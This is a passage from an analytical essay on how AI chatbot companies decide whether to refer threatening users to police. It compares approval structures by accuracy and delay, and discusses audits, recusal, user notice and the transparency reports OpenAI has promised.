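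In Norwegian breast screening, two radiologists score each scan separately. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss whether to recall the woman, and bring in a third radiologist if they can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. In 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, or 23%, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the scan. If the rule had required both to flag it, those women would not have been recalled.

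The discussions also had a drawback. Of 911 cancers diagnosed between screenings, 117 were in women whom at least one radiologist had flagged but whom the radiologists dismissed after discussion. But they dismissed 30,242 women this way, which spared nearly all of them needless tests. A final stage is useful only if it sometimes overrules earlier decisions, and a few mistaken dismissals don't show that this one was too strict.

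People may also change their thresholds when the company changes the order of approvals. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, under certain assumptions, people in a hierarchy should approve more readily than people in a polyarchy, because each knows that someone else checks every project. A specialist who expects a lawyer's review could therefore recommend more doubtful cases. If both loosened their standards so that each recognised 90% of real plans and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless users, together they would catch 1.62 plans with 14 false alarms, which is more plans and fewer false alarms than the original specialist.

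This is the best argument for legal sign-off, but it requires the lawyer to be less strict as well, and a lawyer who worries about privacy lawsuits may be stricter instead. If both reviewers relax too far, each can assume that the other is reading carefully, and both sign off after barely looking.

A single approver also brings the same leanings to every case. Arbuzov distinguishes a judge's lasting bias from noise that varies between decisions. An executive who dismisses threats from teenagers as bravado will do so in every referral, whereas a rota of specialists will probably include some who don't. In Arbuzov's simulation of a hiring process, the company made slightly worse hires when one executive made the final decision than when a fresh panel did. This is only a simulation, but an AI company can test for the same problem by comparing an executive's refusals across types of user.

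### How waiting times combine

In Sah and Stiglitz (1988), *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the committee is the fastest of the three structures and the hierarchy is the slowest. Committee members evaluate a project at the same time, while each level of a hierarchy waits for the one below. Sah and Stiglitz add in a footnote that committee members also need time to talk. If five people each take four minutes to explain their view, that adds twenty minutes when they speak to the whole group, or eighty when each has to explain it separately to the other four.

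At night, reaching people usually takes longer than reading the case or discussing it. Suppose a specialist is available in ten minutes, a lawyer in two hours and an executive in six. If each is contacted only after the previous one has agreed, the waits add up to eight hours and ten minutes. A board that needs all three can contact them at once, but it still waits six hours for the executive. If any one of them can refer the user alone, the wait is ten minutes.

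A company can therefore speed up a chain of approvals by alerting everyone as soon as the first reviewer escalates a case. But the lawyer would lose sleep to alerts about many cases that the specialist later dismissed, and might start ignoring the alerts.

When a board meets on a fixed schedule, the delay depends on when a case arrives. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, describe a hospital unit in Bath that discussed possible recalls once a week. The group decided not to recall 183 of 395 patients over 18 months, so the meetings prevented many needless tests. A case that arrived at a random time would wait an average of three and a half days for a weekly meeting. That may be acceptable for a scan, but a chatbot user could carry out an attack in that time.

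A board can catch more real plans than a single specialist but prevent fewer attacks, because it takes longer to decide. In the independent model, a majority of three catches 1.79 real plans and one specialist catches 1.60. The board prevents fewer attacks than the specialist if more than about 11% of the users it would catch carry out their attacks during the extra waiting time. When half of the board members' answers are shared, that threshold falls to about 6%. The board would still raise fewer false alarms.

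### A flag at 11 p.m. on a Friday

Suppose a college has suspended a student, and at 11 p.m. on a Friday he tells a chatbot that the chemistry department will "remember Monday". He doesn't mention a weapon. Software flags the message at once, and everyone involved lives in the same time zone.

The following times are all assumptions. The first reviewer escalates the case after 40 minutes, and a specialist takes another 45 minutes to pick up and read it. A lawyer is on call and needs a little over an hour. The board meets at noon every day, including weekends. The executive is asleep, sees the message at 8 a.m. and wants to speak to the specialist before approving anything. Everyone eventually favours a referral, which takes ten minutes to prepare.

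| Time | On-call specialist | Legal sign-off | Case review board | Executive approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11:40 p.m. | receives the case | specialist receives the case | specialist receives the case | specialist receives the case |
| Saturday, 12:25 a.m. | decides to refer | specialist pages the lawyer | specialist adds the case to the noon agenda | specialist messages the executive |
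| 12:35 a.m. | **calls the police** | lawyer has not answered | no meeting yet | executive is asleep |
| 1:30 a.m. | | lawyer approves | no meeting yet | executive is asleep |
| 1:40 a.m. | | **specialist calls the police** | no meeting yet | executive is asleep |
| 8:00 a.m. | | | no meeting yet | executive reads the message |
| 10:30 a.m. | | | no meeting yet | executive approves |
| 10:40 a.m. | | | members read the case | **specialist calls the police** |
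| 12:20 p.m. | | | chair decides to refer | |
| 12:30 p.m. | | | **specialist calls the police** | |

If the student plans to attack at 9 a.m. on Monday, the police would have more than 44 hours to act even if the company waited for the board's decision. Letting the on-call specialist decide would give the police about 12 more hours, which may help if they have trouble finding the student, but the company might reasonably prefer the board's judgment in such an ambiguous case.

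Weekend cover makes a much bigger difference. If the lawyer works only on weekdays and opens the file at 9 a.m. on Monday, the police hear at about 9:40, after the attack has begun. A board that meets only on weekdays reaches its decision three hours too late. The executive may be just as slow if nobody can reach them until Monday. A company could adopt any of these arrangements and not notice the problem until a case arrived on a Friday.

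"Remember Monday" also doesn't rule out something happening on Saturday. If the student went to the college at 9 a.m. on Saturday, only the specialist and the on-call lawyer would have acted in time.

### How far the results depend on the numbers

If one person's willingness to refer cases doesn't change, adding someone who can only block them never increases the number of real plans caught or the number of false alarms. Giving another person the power to refer cases never reduces either number. These two results hold however accurate people are and however much their mistakes overlap, because they follow from which cases each rule allows through.

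The board's advantage is less certain. A majority of three catches more real plans than one person only if each member recognises more than half of them. If each recognises 40%, one person catches on average 0.80 of the 2 plans and the majority catches only 0.70. If a company doubts that its reviewers can spot half of the real plans, it should let fewer votes trigger a referral. Even with accurate members, a majority may not be the right rule. In the language-model experiments, Li and Hai got most of their improvement over majority voting by setting the number of votes required according to how serious each of the two errors was relative to the other, and much less from allowing for correlated mistakes.

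The number of real plans affects how reliable the referrals are more than how the rules compare. With 2 real plans among 1,000 cases, about 3% of one specialist's referrals concern a real attacker. With 20, about 25% do. Each rule would catch ten times as many plans, but the rules would still rank in the same order on missed cases and false alarms.

No AI company has published the figures needed to replace these assumptions. Rijo reported more than 200 referrals for OpenAI's third quarter, but the same total could result from very different numbers of escalated and missed cases. At the model's invented rates, and with independent judgments, 200 referrals could come from about 2,000 escalated cases if either of two people could refer, 3,900 if one specialist decided, or 53,000 if two people had to agree. The company would have missed, on average, fewer than one real plan under the first rule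 and about 38 under the last.

OpenAI could narrow this range if its promised safety reports gave the number of escalated cases, how often a later approver refused a recommended referral, and the time from flag to police call, with nights and weekends shown separately. It could also have two specialists read the same sample of cases independently and publish how often they agreed. The agreement rate would show whether the second reader was adding a separate judgment, though not how many real plans both had missed.

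## Checking the decision afterwards

To hold specialists accountable for their decisions, a company has to look for mistakes itself. The police may tell a specialist that a user they referred was harmless, but a specialist who dismisses a dangerous user will only find out if there is an attack, and most bad dismissals will never lead to one.

### What to write down

More than a year after OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge account, the plaintiffs and the company still disagreed about who had decided not to call the police. A one-page record written in June 2025 could have answered that question if it had named who recommended a referral, who decided against it and who disagreed, with the time of each step.

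Dismissals need as full a record as referrals, because an inquiry will focus on the dismissals. The case software can keep a serious case open until someone enters the decider's name. People who disagree should write their own objections, since the person who overruled them may summarise the argument weakly. The decider should also enter a rough estimate of the risk, because after an attack people tend to remember having been more worried than they were.

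An attack may come long after a ban, so a company should keep records of its escalation decisions for several years. But most of the users in these records will be harmless, and the records will contain some of their worst thoughts. A fair compromise is to keep each decision and the passages it relied on, delete the rest, and log everyone who opens the record.

### Rereading cases that nobody referred

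Every week, a specialist who had no part in the original decisions should review a random sample of dismissed cases mixed with a few referred ones. The outcomes should be hidden so that the reviewer can't assume someone has already judged every user harmless. If a case looks dangerous, the reviewer should send it to the specialist on duty at once, since the user may still be planning harm.

The company can't learn from the sample how many attackers it has missed. In the earlier model, with 2 real plans among 1,000 escalated cases, a single specialist dismissed about 948 cases and missed 0.4 real plans on average, or about 1 in every 2,370 dismissals. The company would have to reread about 7,100 dismissed cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one real plan, and the second reader might miss it too. A few hundred cases are enough, however, to measure how often a second specialist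 would have called the police.

Suppose that in one month first reviewers dismiss 20,000 flags and specialists dismiss 900 escalated cases. The company has readers check 200 of the dismissed flags, and they would have referred 1. They also check 300 of the dismissed escalated cases, and would have referred 15. At those rates, first reviewers made about 100 doubtful dismissals and specialists made about 45. But the estimate of 100 is based on a single case, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 550, so the company should reread more flags before it blames anyone. At twenty minutes each, the 500 readings would take one full-time employee about a month.

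In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked Altman for a much larger, one-off review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Altman agreed to do this and to report to the RCMP any case that met the new standard. But according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm that part of the agreement. If OpenAI carried out the review, it has not announced the result.

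O'Leary made a narrower commitment on OpenAI's behalf, promising periodic assessments of the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. These would test the software but not the people who review what it flags.

### Asking the police what happened

The company should ask police about each referral after a week and again after a few months. It can ask whether officers identified the user, whether they visited, whether they found a weapon or other preparations, and whether they think the company should have called. Some forces will refuse to answer, so the company also has to count the referrals whose outcomes are unknown.

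Managers should be careful about using the answers to rate specialists, since even hundreds of sound referrals may not include a single attacker. The answers are more informative when grouped by type of referral. If police find real preparations behind one in twenty referrals that involved a named target and a weapon, and behind none of several hundred that involved only angry language, the company has evidence that a named target and a weapon are better grounds for referral than angry language alone.

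A reviewer of a past decision should see only what the decider could see. O'Leary defended the June 2025 decision by this standard, saying it was based on "what we could see at that time". Outsiders can't apply the standard without the messages and the criteria then in force.

### Staff who disagree

If two specialists have dismissed a case and the first reviewer still thinks somebody is in danger, the reviewer should be able to write to someone outside the chain of command, such as a designated board member, and get a written answer within a few days. The board member shouldn't decide the case, but could notice if the same objection keeps coming up.

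Employees who go outside the company may have less protection than they expect. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But American law generally allows a company to stay silent about a threat, so refusing to call the police may not be a violation. An employee who sent a user's messages to the police on their own would take a further risk. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosures by the provider, and a court might not treat an employee acting against instructions as the provider.

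A company can fill much of this gap by promising in a contract not to punish or sue anyone who in good faith tells the police or a regulator about a danger to life. An anxious employee might then send police to harmless people, so the contract could require staff to raise the concern internally first, unless someone could be hurt before they get an answer.

### When the company is the target

Anthropic's referrals to the San Francisco police show why a company needs rules on when staff should recuse themselves. People who work with the target of a threat may overestimate it, and a company may also welcome a police visit to a persistent critic.

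Some policies allow such referrals. Cheon and colleagues quote a Microsoft page that allows the company to report "some limited information" to police when Microsoft, an employee or a customer is the victim of a crime. The crime need not endanger anyone's life.

A workable rule would exclude the person threatened, and everyone who reports directly to them, from the decision. A specialist from the usual rota would decide the case under the usual threshold. Corporate security could still lock the doors, hire guards and advise the specialist. To test for bias, a second specialist could read the conversation with the threatened person's name and employer replaced by a stranger's. If the first specialist refers the user but the second wouldn't, the company is probably giving its own people special treatment.

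If somebody threatens the chief executive, no employee is fully independent, because they all ultimately work for the chief executive. An outside threat-assessment expert could review such cases within a week, after the specialist has dealt with any urgent danger.

A company can also have a reason not to make a referral. If its chatbot helped a user plan an attack, a referral would let detectives see the chatbot's replies. Anyone responsible for the chatbot's behaviour should therefore step aside too, and the specialist should include the relevant replies in the referral.

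### Who the deciders answer to

Kwon, who oversees OpenAI's investigators and lawyers, told Bond that these teams set the standards for referrals and apply them. If nobody else checks their work, the same executive is responsible for the rules, the decisions and any later finding that the decisions were wrong.

The specialists should report to a head of safety who has no targets for user growth, revenue or press coverage. The people who reread dismissed cases should report to someone else, preferably a committee of the board, as internal auditors do in many companies. Any decision to dismiss the head of safety or cut the team's budget should require the committee's approval. An executive could then no longer quietly punish a specialist for an unwelcome referral, though the team would still not be independent of the business, since directors also care about the company's value.

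### What six companies have published

Outsiders can see very little of this from company documents. Cheon and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, collecting 27 public documents in October 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They use "contextual integrity", a theory that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which someone shared it. A user writes to a chatbot to get a reply, so in their view a company needs a special justification for passing the conversation to the state.

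The eight criteria come mainly from comparing American rules on when doctors, therapists and communications providers may break confidentiality. A "required" criterion has no exceptions, while a "presumptive" one allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents state |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | required | only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
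| Imminent harm | presumptive | only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | presumptive | no company requires one |
| Judgement based on facts, by a human, with the deciding facts published | required | only OpenAI says humans decide; none publishes the facts |
| Suitable recipient, with police only for danger to others | recommended | only OpenAI limits police referrals this way |
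| Minimum necessary information | required | only Microsoft mentions a limit on the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | recommended, for the state | not assessed |
| Notice to users | required in advance, recommended afterwards | only OpenAI describes both its procedure and its criteria; none says it tells users afterwards |

Three evaluators, who also wrote the study, made 48 judgements, eight for each of the six companies, counting notice before and after a referral separately. All three agreed on 41 and split two to one on the other seven. Many judgements only required them to notice that a company had said nothing, which makes the agreement less impressive. They were unanimous for all six companies on notice after a referral, which no company promised, but for only three on how much information a company hands over.

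The results also depend on which document takes priority. OpenAI's safety post limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy of September 2026 still allows sharing with governments for other purposes, including protecting the company's property. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the text that deals specifically with referrals. If the general policies take priority instead, no company limits referrals to imminent danger or to threats to life and safety, and Microsoft's limit on the amount of information no longer applies. The evaluators first gave priority to the general policies, then changed the rule and judged seven of the 48 items again. A company could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that states which document takes priority.

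The findings on human judgement, the deciding facts and notice after a referral are the same whichever document is used. Even OpenAI doesn't say which humans decide. The criteria don't distinguish a specialist from an executive, although the authors recommend that companies disclose who decides.

The study can't show what companies do internally. Anthropic's documents don't mention human review before a referral, yet Florida investigators wrote that a human review team had reported the woman who threatened the sheriff's office. Another company might promise human review but let tired staff approve whatever the software suggests.

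The criteria are also stricter than the break-even rule. In the invented case of the man who threatened his supervisor, the target is clear, but the man gave no date and mentioned no weapon. Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral without a date only if there were concrete evidence of means and preparations, so they would probably tell the company to warn or restrict him instead. An auditor using their criteria would count referring him as a mistake, even though the break-even rule requires it. The company has to publish its rule before anyone can check whether staff followed it.

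### Telling the user about a referral

A user who never learns of a referral can't correct it. If the police visited, the user probably knows already, though perhaps not which messages the company sent. If the police filed the report without acting, the user may have a police record based on a joke and no way to find out. Specialists might also write more carefully if they knew the user would eventually learn what they had sent.

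Telling users that the company has reported them could ruin an investigation. A user who is planning an attack might destroy evidence, hide a weapon or act sooner. Telling only those who ask would be little better, because a dangerous user could ask every week.

Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user once the risk has passed, but delaying or omitting notice if it would obstruct an investigation or increase the danger. The company would have to record its reasons. When authorities ask for data in an emergency, Google already promises to notify the user if it learns that "the emergency has passed".

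Delayed notice could work for police referrals if the company set a date for telling the user, because otherwise a temporary delay could easily become permanent. The company might tell users after 90 days unless the police asked for longer, and warn the police two weeks beforehand. Someone other than the person who decided on the referral would approve each extension. Ninety days is a guess, and a long terrorism investigation would need more, but most false alarms should be over by then.

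Notifying users could also make them more guarded. Cheon and colleagues cite research finding that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden revelations about government surveillance. Chatbot users could react the same way, although rumours of secret referrals may make them just as guarded.

### OpenAI's Community Safety Report

Outsiders should learn more in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026. Rijo reports that the document will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings" but no particular figures, so it can decide what counts as meaningful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's October post also left out how many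 accounts it had banned or paused.

To let outsiders judge how OpenAI makes these decisions, the report would need at least six figures:

| Figure | How to count it | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | violence only, with the number of users as well as conversations | how much the software sends to staff |
| Escalations | cases that first reviewers passed on | how much first reviewers filter out |
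| Recommendations overruled | by the role of the person who overruled them | who really decides |
| Time to decision | from flag to decision, with the median and the slowest 5% | whether urgent cases wait overnight |
| Referrals | one per user, however many agencies hear of it | how often the company calls the police |
| Outcomes | for the previous six months, including "unknown" | how many referrals police found useful |

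OpenAI could report its investigators' recommendations the way it already reports government requests. Its half-yearly report gives the number of requests received and the number that led to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, authorities made 10 emergency requests and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. Similar figures for investigators' recommendations would show how often those recommendations were turned down.

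If OpenAI reported that nobody had overruled a recommendation, its executives might be staying out of the decisions, or its investigators might have stopped recommending referrals they expected executives to reject. Publishing how often the second readers disagreed with dismissals would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether companies can police themselves

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told Bond that nobody has "independent authority over the companies building this technology", and that the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed the danger of relying on self-regulation instead of requiring companies to report violent threats. Eby, British Columbia's premier, similarly told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to Global News. The changes OpenAI has made since the shooting are all voluntary, as The Next Web (2026)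 noted, so future management could reverse them.

The strongest reply is about privacy. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that companies should be more open instead of making more reports to police. Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and sees no significant difference with chatbots. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator, rejected the comparison on the grounds that chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive". Mac's point is a good reason to hold companies responsible for what their chatbots write, but it doesn't make a user's own messages any less private.

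An outside authority that decided individual cases would have to read the conversations. If it were a government body, the state would see the private thoughts of every escalated user, including the great majority whose cases a company now dismisses without telling anyone. The authority would also have to work at night, and a regulator used to investigations that take years would struggle to decide a case within an hour. Canadian privacy regulators opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, and announced their findings in 2026, though that inquiry concerned how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT and was never meant to be quick.

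These are good reasons to leave individual decisions with the company, but they do not address Marple's complaint that nobody independent checks the decisions afterwards. An outsider could check them without passing any conversations to the state.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, offers a possible template. Four outside organisations are evaluating the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, under rules that cover secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Under similar rules, a threat-assessment expert could read a random sample of dismissed cases at OpenAI's offices, with the users' names removed, and publish how often they would have called the police. Users would lose some privacy because one more stranger would read their conversations.

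Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said OpenAI would provide a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users, and that he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine it. The institute could tell from such a report whether the design was sensible, but it would need to see actual cases to know whether staff were deciding them well.

A company can end voluntary inspections after a bad result. A law could prevent that, and a court order might too. According to Bot Mutiny, British Columbia's lawsuit seeks an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. A judge who granted such an order could include regular outside inspections in it.
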